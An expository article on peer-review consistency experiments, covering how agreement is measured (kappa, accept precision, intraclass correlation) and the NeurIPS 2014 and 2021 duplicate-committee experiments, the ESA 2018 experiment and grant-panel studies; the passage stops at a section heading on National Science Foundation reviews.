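# Consistency experiments on peer review of scientific papers and grants

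## How paper and grant review work, and how agreement is measured

In peer review, conferences, journals and funding agencies ask researchers to judge other researchers' work before publishing or funding it. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, estimate that peer review allocates more than 95% of academic medical research funding.

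A consistency experiment tests how much the verdict on a paper or proposal depends on who reviews it. The organisers send the same submission to two or more groups of experts, keep each group unaware of the others' verdicts, and compare the results. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the main machine-learning conferences, ran two such experiments, in 2014 and 2021, and researchers have run similar ones on grant proposals. Much of the other evidence comes from ordinary review records in which several reviewers scored the same submission. Interpreting this evidence requires some knowledge of what reviewers do and care with percentages.

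### From submission to decision

The main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290 (24.52%), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The conference's fact sheet for that year lists 21,921 reviewers and 1,985 area chairs (NeurIPS, 2025). An area chair is a researcher who makes sure that each paper in a batch gets proper reviews, then uses those reviews to make a decision.

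Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, each reviewer writes a review, rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives it an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The area chair then writes an initial meta-review, a short note on which concerns could still change the outcome. The authors reply in writing, then discuss the paper with the reviewers and area chair for about a week. The reviewers and area chair continue the discussion for another week without the authors. Finally, the area chair revises the meta-review, recommends acceptance or rejection, and goes over the decision with a senior area chair, who discusses it with the program chairs in charge of the whole conference. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled this process to run from 29 May to 24 September 2026.

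No formula turns the scores into a decision. The handbook tells area chairs not to focus too much on scores, and it lets them overrule even unanimous reviewers if they give a justification as thorough as a full review. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), which introduced the early meta-review as a pilot, states that the area chairs' judgment largely determines the programme. Two committees can therefore reach different decisions on a paper because they had different reviewers, or because two area chairs drew different conclusions from similar reviews. Other venues in the field share the basic structure. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024), which cover papers in computational linguistics, a complete review consists of three reviews and one meta-review.

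Grant panels give more weight to a meeting. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, describes its usual procedure in *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At least three members of a review group write critiques of an application and give it preliminary scores from 1 to 9 for its likely overall impact. The group generally discusses only the better-scoring half of its applications. After the discussion, every voting member enters a score, including those who wrote no critique, and the average becomes the application's final score. Because the number of applications has since surged, most groups now discuss only 30–35% of them, under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The middle third is not discussed but can still be funded.

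A funding line then separates the funded proposals from the rest. In the simplest case, the funder ranks proposals by score and funds them from the top until the budget runs out. In *Excellence 0925 Evaluation Results*, a ranked list from a Cypriot funder, the proposals ranked 31 to 41 are all marked "Below available budget", and their scores range only from 13.28 down to 13.13. When scores are this close, a slightly more generous reviewer could move a proposal up several places.

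Around half of NIH's institutes used to set such a line, called a payline, although they could fund applications outside it in special cases. NIH (2025) announced that its institutes would stop relying on paylines from January 2026. Staff now draw up funding plans that weigh the reviews against factors such as career stage, geographic balance and available funds, and the institute directors make the decisions (NIH, 2026). A second panel's score would therefore no longer be enough to determine what a second NIH decision would have been.

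Panel meetings also complicate measurement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) warn that scores may converge after a discussion because members defer to authority or anchor on the first opinion they hear, not because their judgment has improved. A single consensus score also hides how far apart the members were. Measuring how well reviewers agree therefore requires their scores from before the meeting, and measuring how well panels agree requires a second panel, which is expensive and which few funders have paid for.

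### Agreement between two decisions

Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and two committees, working separately, each accept 25. If they give the same verdict on 70 of the papers, their agreement rate is 70%.

Suppose that both committees had picked papers at random, each accepting 25%. The chance that both would accept a given paper is 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, and the chance that both would reject it is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%. On average, they would agree on 62.5 of 100 papers. Most of this agreement would come from rejections, because each committee rejects most papers.

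| Papers out of 100 | Two committees choosing at random (expected) | The two committees in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 6.25 | 10 |
| Only committee A accepts | 18.75 | 15 |
| Only committee B accepts | 18.75 | 15 |
| Both reject | 56.25 | 60 |
| Same verdict | 62.5 | 70 |

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 NeurIPS experiment as that year's program chairs, use the same baseline of a random committee with a 25% acceptance rate in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The level of agreement expected by chance depends on the acceptance rate. Two random panels at a funder that accepts 10% of proposals would agree 82% of the time, so raw agreement figures from venues with different acceptance rates can't be compared directly.

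The same table gives several better measures. The disagreement rate is the share of all papers that one committee accepts and the other rejects, here 30%. Its chance baseline, the rate expected if both committees accepted a share *a* of papers at random, is 2*a*(1−*a*), here 37.5%. The example committees disagree only a fifth less often than that.

Accept precision is the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepts. Here it is 10 out of 25, or 40%, compared with 25% by chance. The flip rate is the share that the other committee rejects, here 60%. If the committees accept different numbers of papers, each measure has two values, which Cortes and Lawrence average. One list in their appendix uses the name "accept precision" for the flip rate. The committees agree more often on rejections, with the other committee also rejecting 60 of the 75 rejected papers, or 80%, but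 chance alone would give 75%.

Cortes and Lawrence observe that an author about to submit a paper cares about the disagreement rate. Someone browsing the accepted papers wants to know the accept precision, which is the share of those papers that would be accepted again if the review were rerun. Accept precision is the figure an experiment estimates with the most error, because it uses only the accepted papers. In the example, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for accept precision, which uses 25 papers, and under 5 points for the disagreement rate, which uses all 100.

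Kappa puts the comparison with chance into a single number. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

κ = (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20

A kappa of 0 means the committees agree no more than if they chose papers at random, and 1 means they agree perfectly. When both committees accept the same share *a* of papers, kappa also equals (accept precision − *a*) / (1 − *a*), which gives (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20 again. This formula makes it easy to compare studies that report accept precision with studies that report kappa.

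Basic kappa measures agreement between two judges who each sort every item into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more than two judges, with missing scores, and with different reviewers for different papers, which is how review normally works. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between scores for the same submission and *D*ₑ is the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. Accept and reject verdicts either match or they don't, while numerical scores are usually compared by their squared difference, so a 2 against a 6 counts much more than a 5 against a 6. In the example, alpha is 1 − 30/37.5, or 0.20, the same as kappa apart from a tiny correction for sample size.

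### Agreement between scores

Decisions are less informative than scores, because two committees can score a paper almost identically and still reach opposite decisions. Studies of ordinary review therefore mostly use scores to examine why two reviewers rate the same submission differently.

In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) divide unwanted variability in human judgment into level, pattern and occasion noise. Level noise is a consistent difference in severity between reviewers. For example, one reviewer may tend to give a 3 where colleagues give a 4, whatever the paper. Pattern noise depends on the pairing of reviewer and submission. Hesselberg and colleagues, who apply these categories to grant review, describe one reviewer who is harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals and another who is harsher on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is variation within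 one reviewer, who might have scored the same application a point higher on a different day.

Review records can reveal level noise, because most reviewers score several submissions and a severe one is severe across the lot. They can hardly ever separate pattern noise from occasion noise, since funders and conferences don't normally ask a reviewer to score the same submission twice from scratch. The model that Cortes and Lawrence fitted to the NeurIPS scores has the same limits. It treats the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

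*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the part of the score common to all reviewers of the paper, *b* is the reviewer's severity, and *ε* is the remainder, which includes both pattern noise and occasion noise. Cortes and Lawrence call *f* the paper's objective quality, but *f* would also include any prejudice that every reviewer shared.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between submissions. In the model, it is the variance of *f* divided by the variance of all the parts together. Correcting the scores for severity first removes *b* from the sum and raises the ICC. The ICC of one review is called the single-review reliability. It equals the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores of the same submissions, because *f* is the only part they share. An ICC of 0.75 is a common threshold for "good" reliability. Single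 reviews of grant proposals usually fall far below it, with values near 0.2 in several of the studies Guthrie and colleagues collected.

Conferences and funders don't rely on single reviews, of course, and averaging helps. The mean of *k* reviews keeps all of the common part, while the variance of the remainder shrinks to a *k*-th of its size. If one review has reliability *ρ*, the mean has reliability *ρ* / (*ρ* + (1−*ρ*)/*k*), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

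reliability of the mean = *kρ* / (1 + (*k*−1)*ρ*)

At the Norwegian Cancer Society, Hesselberg and colleagues estimated the reliability of one review at 0.29. By the formula, two reviews give 0.45, four give 0.62, seven give 0.74 and eight give 0.77. Seven is just below the threshold, so the society would need eight reviewers per application. It had fewer than five on average. The formula also gives the committee-level correlation, which is the correlation between the mean scores that two independent committees, each with *k* reviewers, give the same submissions. These calculations assume that reviewers' errors are independent. Adding reviewers does not reduce shared bias, which is error that the reviewers have in common.

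The ICC depends on how much the submissions differ, as well as on how closely the reviewers agree. At the Foundation Dam, another of the Norwegian funders, reviewers differed from an application's mean score by an average of only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, less than at any of the other three. Yet Dam also had the lowest single-review reliability, 0.18. Its scores varied so little that even small differences between reviewers were large relative to the differences between applications. Statisticians call this range restriction. It lowers reliability wherever weak submissions have already been removed, so a low ICC in such a pool is not by itself a sign of careless reviewing, though it does mean that the scores are a poor guide to ranking the remaining submissions.

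### Reliability and validity

The measures so far all concern reliability, or how well judgments agree with one another. High agreement does not guarantee validity, the extent to which judgments track what they are meant to measure. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of a conference whose committees accept the papers with the most references. Two such committees would always agree, so kappa would be 1 and accept precision would be 100%, even though their selections would be terrible.

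In classical test theory, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A single review with a reliability of 0.29 can therefore correlate at most 0.54 with later success, however success is defined, and a mean score with a reliability of 0.65 at most 0.81. Hesselberg and colleagues compare noisy review to a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 °C when taken moments apart, which nobody could trust, however good the reason for the variation.

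A conference should not necessarily try to maximize agreement. Cortes and Lawrence argue that since committees will make mistakes anyway, it may be better if they make different ones, because consistent mistakes would shut out the same kind of paper every time. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects useful differences in expertise, but they draw a limit where a plausible change of reviewers would reverse a funding decision, at which point who reads the application matters more than what is in it. The case for tolerating noise is probably stronger for conference papers, which can soon be submitted elsewhere, than for a grant that a laboratory depends on for its next few years.

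Measuring validity is harder than measuring agreement because nobody has a list of the papers that should have been accepted to compare with the decisions. Cortes and Lawrence used citation counts instead, which reflect attention from other researchers but not, for instance, whether industry adopted the idea.

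## Duplicate-committee experiments at NeurIPS, 2014 and 2021

In 2014, NeurIPS program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence put a tenth of the submissions through the review process twice. The conference was then called NIPS, and many researchers still call this "the NIPS experiment". The 2021 program chairs repeated it, when the conference received more than five times as many papers as in 2014.

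The design takes a lot of extra reviewing work but needs few assumptions. Two separate committees each take a duplicated paper through reviews, author replies, discussion and a final decision, so the comparison covers every stage that could affect the outcome.

### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random. They also divided the reviewers into two committees at random, but split the area chairs by hand so that both committees had experts in every field. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2015) reports a total of 1,474 reviewers and 92 area chairs. Each committee reviewed the 170 papers separately, with at least three reviewers per paper, and the authors wrote two replies. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did, so authors lost only the time it took to write a second reply.

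The reviewers did not know which papers had a second copy, but the area chairs did. Cortes and Lawrence told the chairs to give these papers no special treatment. They concede that some chairs may have been slightly generous anyway. The two committees accepted 25.6% of the duplicated papers on average, compared with 23.1% for the rest of the conference. With so few papers, the gap could easily be due to chance.

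Four papers dropped out before the end. The committees' verdicts on the other 166 were as follows.

| 2014 | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. One line of Cortes and Lawrence's paper misprints this as 25.0%, but their appendix has the right figure. Two committees choosing at random, at the acceptance rates in the table, would have disagreed on 38.7%. Kappa is therefore 0.33, about a third of the way from random choice to perfect agreement. Some accounts give 31% because they calculate chance disagreement from a rounded acceptance rate of 25%.

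The other committee also accepted 44 of the 87 accepted papers, giving an accept precision of 50.6%, compared with 26% expected by chance. This result is the source of the often-repeated claim that half the papers at NeurIPS would change if the review process were rerun. The sample is small, however, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for accept precision at about 38% to 64%, so the share of the programme that would change could be anywhere from a little over a third to nearly two-thirds. The whole range is clearly better than chance. Rejections were more stable, with the other committee confirming about 82% of them, compared with 74% expected by chance.

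Cortes and Lawrence calibrated the scores to correct for each reviewer's severity. The two committees' mean calibrated scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Reviewers also judged whether a paper might have a major impact on part of the field, and the correlation between the committees' answers was only 0.27. Surprisingly, the correlation was higher, at 0.39, for reviewers' ratings of their own confidence. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make any reviewer more confident.

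They also tracked the score correlation while the reviews came in. It started high, fell as they chased late reviewers, and recovered once the reviewers began to discuss the papers. The dip may just be noise, because the estimates at each date were very uncertain, but late reviews could also have caused it. They gave higher scores than punctual reviews, with less confidence, and were slightly shorter.

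### Forecasts and reactions

The disagreement rate was close to what people had forecast. Before reviewing began, Cortes guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, as Lawrence (2024) recalls in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*. A week before the results came out, they also asked users of SciCast, a public forecasting platform, whose median guess was around 30%.

The result still caused a stir, largely because of a blog post by Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who had attended the conference. In *The NIPS Experiment*, Price (2014) argued that most people had misunderstood the figure of about 25%. He cared about the flip rate, which he calculated to be 57%, while most people he had spoken to expected something like 30%.

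The two ways of stating the result are linked by simple arithmetic. Every disagreement is an acceptance by exactly one committee. If the committees disagree on a share *D* of all papers and each accepts a share *a*, then

flip rate = *D* / (2*a*)

The committees aimed to accept 22.5% of papers. At that rate, the 30% disagreement that SciCast users forecast would mean a flip rate of two-thirds. The users had predicted less consistency than the conference showed, though probably few of them had thought of their forecast in terms of a flip rate.

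Price's 57% was an inference, and it turned out to be too high. He knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers but not how many each had accepted, so he assumed that both had hit the target of 22.5%, or 37 to 38 papers each. In fact they accepted 43 and 44, and the flip rate was 49%, well inside the interval of 40% to 75% that Price gave. By then, other blogs had repeated his estimate. Computational Complexity's *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), for instance, reported that both committees had accepted about 16 papers and both had rejected 107, but the actual numbers were 22 and 101.

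John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who had helped to run ICML, another large conference in the field, in 2012, called the flip rate "arbitrariness". He put it at roughly 60% in Communications of the ACM and noted that this was much closer to the 78% of a purely random process than to zero. The published table gives a lower flip rate, 49% against 74% by chance, but this is still closer to random choice than to perfect agreement.

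Langford did not conclude that the process was unfair, since a lottery is arbitrary but in one sense perfectly fair. Like Cortes and Lawrence, who gave the example of counting references, he noted that a conference could eliminate arbitrariness by following a meaningless rule. He suspected that some of the disagreement came from NeurIPS's breadth, since its reviewers differ about which problems matter, and wondered whether small, focused conferences would do better.

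Price looked for a process that could have produced the result. In his simplest model, each committee rejects the worse half of the submissions and tosses a coin for each of the others. For 166 papers, this predicts that both committees accept about 21, disagree on 42 and both reject 104. The actual numbers were 22, 43 and 101, a very close fit for such a simple model.

The opposite model fits just as well. In this model there are no clear rejects, but any committee would accept the best 10% or so of submissions, and the committees choose at random among the rest. (Price put this share at 7%, using his lower acceptance rate.) The expected counts are again almost exactly those in the table. So the accept and reject totals show how much the committees agreed overall, but not whether they agreed about the best papers or about the worst. Finding out would require finer-grained verdicts than accept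 and reject.

### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions and had more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs and 95 senior area chairs. Researchers often complained that its reviewing had become noisier as it grew. That year's program chairs repeated the experiment to find out, and published the full results as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

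They again chose 10% of the submissions at random. They assigned two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers to each chosen paper, then split these people at random between the original and a copy. The two area chairs always reported to different senior area chairs. Because the reviewer pool was not divided in two beforehand, they could draw each paper's reviewers from the whole pool, which made it easier to find suitable ones.

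The blinding was also stricter than in 2014, as even the area chairs did not know about the experiment. Staff at OpenReview, the platform that hosted the process, gave the copies ID numbers left over from withdrawn submissions so that they would not stand out. Authors whose papers were duplicated would receive two sets of reviews, so the program chairs told them about the experiment the day before and asked them to answer each set independently and keep the experiment secret.

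The table below shows the recommendations for the 882 duplicated papers that were still under consideration when the first reviews went out. Most accepted papers at NeurIPS appear only as posters, but a few also receive a talk (an "oral") or a lesser distinction (a "spotlight").

| 2021: original (rows) and copy (columns) | Oral or spotlight | Poster | Reject | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral or spotlight | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
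| Poster | 9 | 74 | 94 | 0 |
| Reject | 13 | 83 | 462 | 0 |
| Withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 118 |

The two committees both accepted 99 papers and disagreed on 203, a disagreement rate of 23.0%. The rate expected by chance was 35.1%, so kappa was 0.34. Of the committees' 401 total acceptances, 203 were of papers that the other committee rejected, a flip rate of 50.6%.

In 2014, the other committee confirmed 50.6% of acceptances and overturned 49.4%. In 2021, the percentages happened to be reversed, with 49.4% confirmed and 50.6% overturned. Sources quote both figures, sometimes under the same name. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a study that uses both experiments as benchmarks, clarifies which is which. The difference matters little in practice, since both figures are about half.

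The 118 withdrawn papers affect the disagreement rate more. Their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, so neither committee reached a decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues kept these papers in the total because authors are more likely to withdraw after bad reviews. This in effect counts them as 118 agreements to reject, which is reasonable because both committees would probably have rejected most of them. But the committees might have disagreed on a few. Without the withdrawn papers, the disagreement rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%.

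### Whether reviewing became less consistent

Leaving out the withdrawn papers also makes for a fairer comparison with 2014, when the 166 papers were only those that completed the process.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2021 without withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 | 764 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Chance baseline | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
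| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Accept precision | 50.6% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Share of one committee's rejections that the other accepted | 18% | 15% | 18% |

The results for the two years are almost identical when compared on the same basis. The acceptance rates match, the disagreement rates differ by no more than one percentage point, and the share of rejected papers that the other committee would have accepted no longer appears to fall from 18% to 15%.

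Beygelzimer and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no evidence that reviewing became noisier as the conference grew, but the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction. Huang calculated a 95% interval of 19.2% to 32.6% for the 2014 disagreement rate, compared with 20.2% to 25.8% for 2021. The intervals for kappa are very roughly 0.16 to 0.50 for 2014 and 0.27 to 0.42 for 2021. The 2021 data do rule out the possibility that decisions at a very large conference are close to random.

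The number of reviews per paper may also have changed. Huang examined public records of 2,768 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and found that they usually had four reviews each, whereas the 2014 conference promised at least three. An extra review should make a committee's average score a little more reliable. If committees in 2021 had more reviews but did not agree more often, individual reviews may have become slightly less reliable. Any such decline would be small, and these experiments are too imprecise to detect it.

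The two committees' scores also agreed about as closely as in 2014. The correlation between their mean scores was 0.575 for the initial reviews and 0.586 at the end of the process, compared with 0.55 in 2014. After the initial reviews, authors replied and reviewers discussed the papers and revised their scores, but agreement between the committees barely increased. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers correct their mistakes, the two committees' scores should have converged. Discussion may still have improved decisions in ways the scores don't reflect, since the area chairs also read the arguments.

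### Stricter and looser thresholds

The 2021 area chairs also recorded how firm each recommendation was. For example, they could mark a poster as one that "can be bumped down" to a rejection, or a rejection as one that could be bumped up. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to estimate what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Chance baseline | Kappa | Flip rate |
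|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 0.08 | 89% |
| All except the weakest posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 27% | 0.25 | 63% |
| As actually recommended | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 0.34 | 51% |
| Also the strongest rejections | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45% | 0.35 | 43% |

The strictest conference has the lowest disagreement rate because committees that reject nearly everything agree on most papers by chance. But relative to chance, it is by far the least consistent, with one committee rejecting almost nine in ten of the papers the other accepted. Langford had expected something like this after the first experiment, observing that if a conference accepted a single paper, a second committee would almost certainly pick a different one.

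Accepting more papers than NeurIPS did in 2021 would have barely changed kappa. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore advise future program chairs that a much more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary, but that accepting more papers might not make decisions appreciably less arbitrary. The estimates are approximate because area chairs sometimes forgot to update their marks when senior colleagues moved a paper across the acceptance line late in the process, which left nine duplicated papers labelled as rejections that could be bumped down.

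The published version of the first row has a small error, giving the disagreement rate as 5.8%. One committee chose 29 papers for orals and spotlights and the other chose 25, with 3 in common, so they disagreed on 48 of 882, or 5.4%. The 5.8% matches the share of papers that at least one committee chose, which includes the 3 they agreed on. The same error would explain why *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer and colleagues' first account, published in December 2021, gives an improvement over chance of only 3%, while the later paper gives 8%.

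Three papers in common is more than the one or so expected by chance, but it is low agreement on a distinction that researchers put on their CVs. More surprisingly, the other committee rejected papers recommended for spotlights about as often as those recommended for posters (26 of 48, or 54%, compared with 177 of 347, or 51%). It accepted all six papers recommended for orals, though only as posters, and six papers are too few to conclude much from. Part of the explanation is that chairs choose papers for spotlights and orals for their interest to a broad audience as well as for their scores, and Beygelzimer and colleagues think this may be more subjective than scoring.

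Agreement was also low on which papers raised ethical concerns. Reviewers could flag a paper for an extra review by ethics specialists. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Kappa was 0.11, much lower than for acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers' uncertainty about what they should flag.

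### Why the committees disagreed

After the 2021 decisions, the program chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written, and asked them to explain the difference. In 48% of the responses, they called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

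Before they knew about the experiment, area chairs marked which of their decisions were borderline. If a poster that could be bumped down counts as agreeing with a rejection, and a rejection that could be bumped up counts as agreeing with an ordinary poster, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. In roughly 60 of the 203 disputes, then, at least one committee would have been content with the opposite decision. In the remaining disputes, about 140, the committees differed more substantially. For 24 papers, every member of one committee favoured acceptance and every member of the other favoured rejection.

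It's hard to know how much weight to give the explanations. The program chairs received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers, and heard from both committees on only 18. The respondents may have been the more diligent chairs. They also had a reason to defend decisions they had just made. Calling a paper borderline is an easy way to accept the other committee's decision without giving up one's own.

Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. These cases are more worrying than differences of taste, because one committee was presumably mistaken. The worst of them seem to have been rare. NeurIPS accepted any duplicated paper that either committee recommended, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a main result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The program chairs rejected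 four papers on these grounds, and the committees argued over whether a flaw was fatal in two more, making six papers out of 203. Most disputes were apparently about whether the work was interesting or thorough enough, not whether it was correct, although both committees could have missed the same error.

Authors may have added to the disagreement by replying unequally to the two sets of reviews. Many did not want to write two careful replies in a week, and some told the program chairs that they would respond only for the copy with better scores. In 50 cases, authors commented only on the better-scored copy. NeurIPS accepted just two of these 50 papers, so they can account for only a few of the 203 disagreements. But other authors probably answered both sets of reviews and put more work into one. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of papers outside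 the experiment. The gap is too large to be chance, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that half-hearted replies are part of the reason. If so, committees that receive equally good replies may disagree on slightly fewer than 23% of papers.

### Disagreement between co-authors

A survey from the same conference suggests that reviewers may disagree because the papers are hard to rank, whereas all the explanations above attribute disagreement to faults in reviewing. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked everyone who had submitted more than one paper to NeurIPS 2021 to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Some pairs of researchers had written two or more papers together, so they ranked the same papers, without seeing each other's answers. When both gave a strict order, they disagreed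 about which of two joint papers was better 32% of the time.

Random ranking would give 50% agreement, so the co-authors got about 36% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is close to the committees' kappa of 0.34, although ranking two papers is a different task from accepting a quarter of a large set of submissions. Authors also disagreed with the conference about as often as with each other. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher in 34% of cases.

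Rastogi and colleagues conclude that it may be "fundamentally hard or impossible" to rank papers objectively. Many statistical models of peer review assume that each paper has a true quality, which reviewers observe with some error. They argue that if papers had a true quality, their authors should know it better than anyone, but coauthors also disagree about the papers they wrote together.

The survey is better evidence that this is hard than that it is impossible. Co-authors know their work well, but they are not neutral judges of it. A researcher may well prefer a paper they led to one where they only ran a few experiments, and two co-authors will often have led different papers. Papers from the same group may also be closer in quality than two random submissions, which makes any ranking of them less stable. Authors provided only about a third of the requested rankings, and the comparison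 between co-authors uses 1,357 pairs of answers, including ties. Still, if people who spent months on the work also disagree about it, limited time and expertise can't fully explain disagreement over research.

Authors also predicted their own results poorly. The survey form included NeurIPS's recent acceptance rate of about 21%, yet the median author gave their own paper a 70% chance of acceptance. Forecasts of up to 35% were quite accurate. Higher forecasts were unrelated to the outcome, so papers whose authors were nearly certain of acceptance did no better than those whose authors gave them even odds. Overconfidence is the obvious reason, but the committees' inconsistency also limited how well anyone could predict their decisions.

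### Experiments at other conferences

Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, ran a smaller and more detailed experiment at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA). Bast chaired the conference's track for practical work, which received 51 valid submissions. Two committees of 12 each reviewed every submission, normally with three reviews per paper from each committee. Bast (2018) writes in *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* that the committees had the same mix of gender, seniority, continent and research topics, and followed the same written procedure. Unlike the NeurIPS committees of 2021, they could have known about the experiment, because the University of Freiburg published the design in advance.

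Each committee accepted 11 of the 51 papers, and 7 of these were the same. They therefore disagreed on 8 papers, or 15.7%, against 33.8% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.54. This fits Langford's guess that small, focused conferences would be more consistent, but with so few papers kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and the NeurIPS values are well within that range. In a later article, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* in Communications of the ACM, Bast gives the overlap as 58%. It was actually 64%, and would have been 58% if each committee had accepted 12 papers. The article also compares ESA with an overlap of 43% for NeurIPS 2014, which is Price's early estimate and too low.

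ESA mainly contributes evidence on a question that Price's models left open, whether committees agree about the best papers or about the worst. Reviewers scored each paper from −2 to +2, and Bast compared the full sets of scores. A "clear reject" had at least one −2 and nothing above zero. One committee had 20 of these and the other had 17, and neither committee considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. A "clear accept" had +2 from every reviewer. Nine papers were clear accepts in one committee, and the other committee rejected four of them. Only two papers, 4% of the submissions, were clear accepts in both.

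So Price's first model, in which many papers are reliably bad and the choice among the others is close to a lottery, describes ESA much better than the reverse. The NeurIPS spotlights suggest a similar pattern at the top end. Bast found no natural cutoff among the better papers, but did find some agreement on their order, so "lottery" is a bit too strong. The grey zone around the threshold at ESA covered almost every paper that wasn't a clear reject, although committees tend to imagine that zone as small.

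The committees seriously disagreed on only one paper, where their verdicts differed by three or more levels on Bast's five-level scale. All the reviewers on one committee gave this paper +2 and praised its strong results, while those on the other doubted that the results meant much. The written reviews also showed partial agreement. Where at least two reviewers on the same committee commented on a paper's writing, one praised it and another criticised it in 26% of cases, compared with 44% if they had given their opinions at random. Agreement was slightly better on the quality of the results and of the evaluation.

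Discussion seems to have helped more at ESA than at NeurIPS. Bast measured how similarly the two committees ranked the papers that were at least in contention, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is identical. The similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.63, a statistically significant increase, after reviewers had read each other's reviews and discussed the papers one by one. It then fell to 0.58 after the committees compared the remaining papers and voted on them, a step meant to settle the hard cases. The initial rise may partly be because Bast took great care to get an answer from every reviewer, whereas online discussions often stall when someone forgets to reply.

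Bast thinks ESA's consistency is probably an upper bound for computer science conferences, because ESA had a close-knit community, matched committees, detailed instructions and constant reminders. "Upper bound" is a little strong for such a small sample, but most of these advantages would be hard to reproduce at a conference with thousands of reviewers.

Few other conferences have tried anything similar. In 2019 the organisers of PoPETs, a venue for research on privacy technology, proposed repeating the NIPS experiment in their field. *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, from Google Research, describes an experiment at the 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining that compared reviewers who knew the authors' names with reviewers who didn't. A difference between the two groups could come from bias as well as noise, so it doesn't measure consistency in the same way.

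One likely reason for the shortage is the burden on the conference. The 2021 experiment added about 10% to the work of a committee that was already hard to staff, and led NeurIPS to accept 92 papers it would otherwise have rejected. Bast is unconvinced, because computer science has so many conferences that an occasional experiment at one of them would hardly add to the total load. In October 2026, Huang still listed the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of how often a different set of reviewers would change a conference's decision. The list omits the ESA experiment, but it suggests that no large machine-learning conference has published another such experiment since 2021.

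## Experiments in which several reviewers or panels judge the same grant proposals

More than thirty years before the first NeurIPS experiment, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon had 150 research proposals reviewed a second time. Few grant experiments since then have repeated an entire decision, as NeurIPS did. Most repeat only the reviews, or ask experienced reviewers to hold a mock panel with no money to give out. They are therefore weaker evidence of how often a funding decision would change, but better evidence of why reviewers disagree. Researchers can film the meetings, collect dozens of reviews of one proposal, or ask a reviewer to score the same material twice.

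### A second set of reviews at the National Science Foundation

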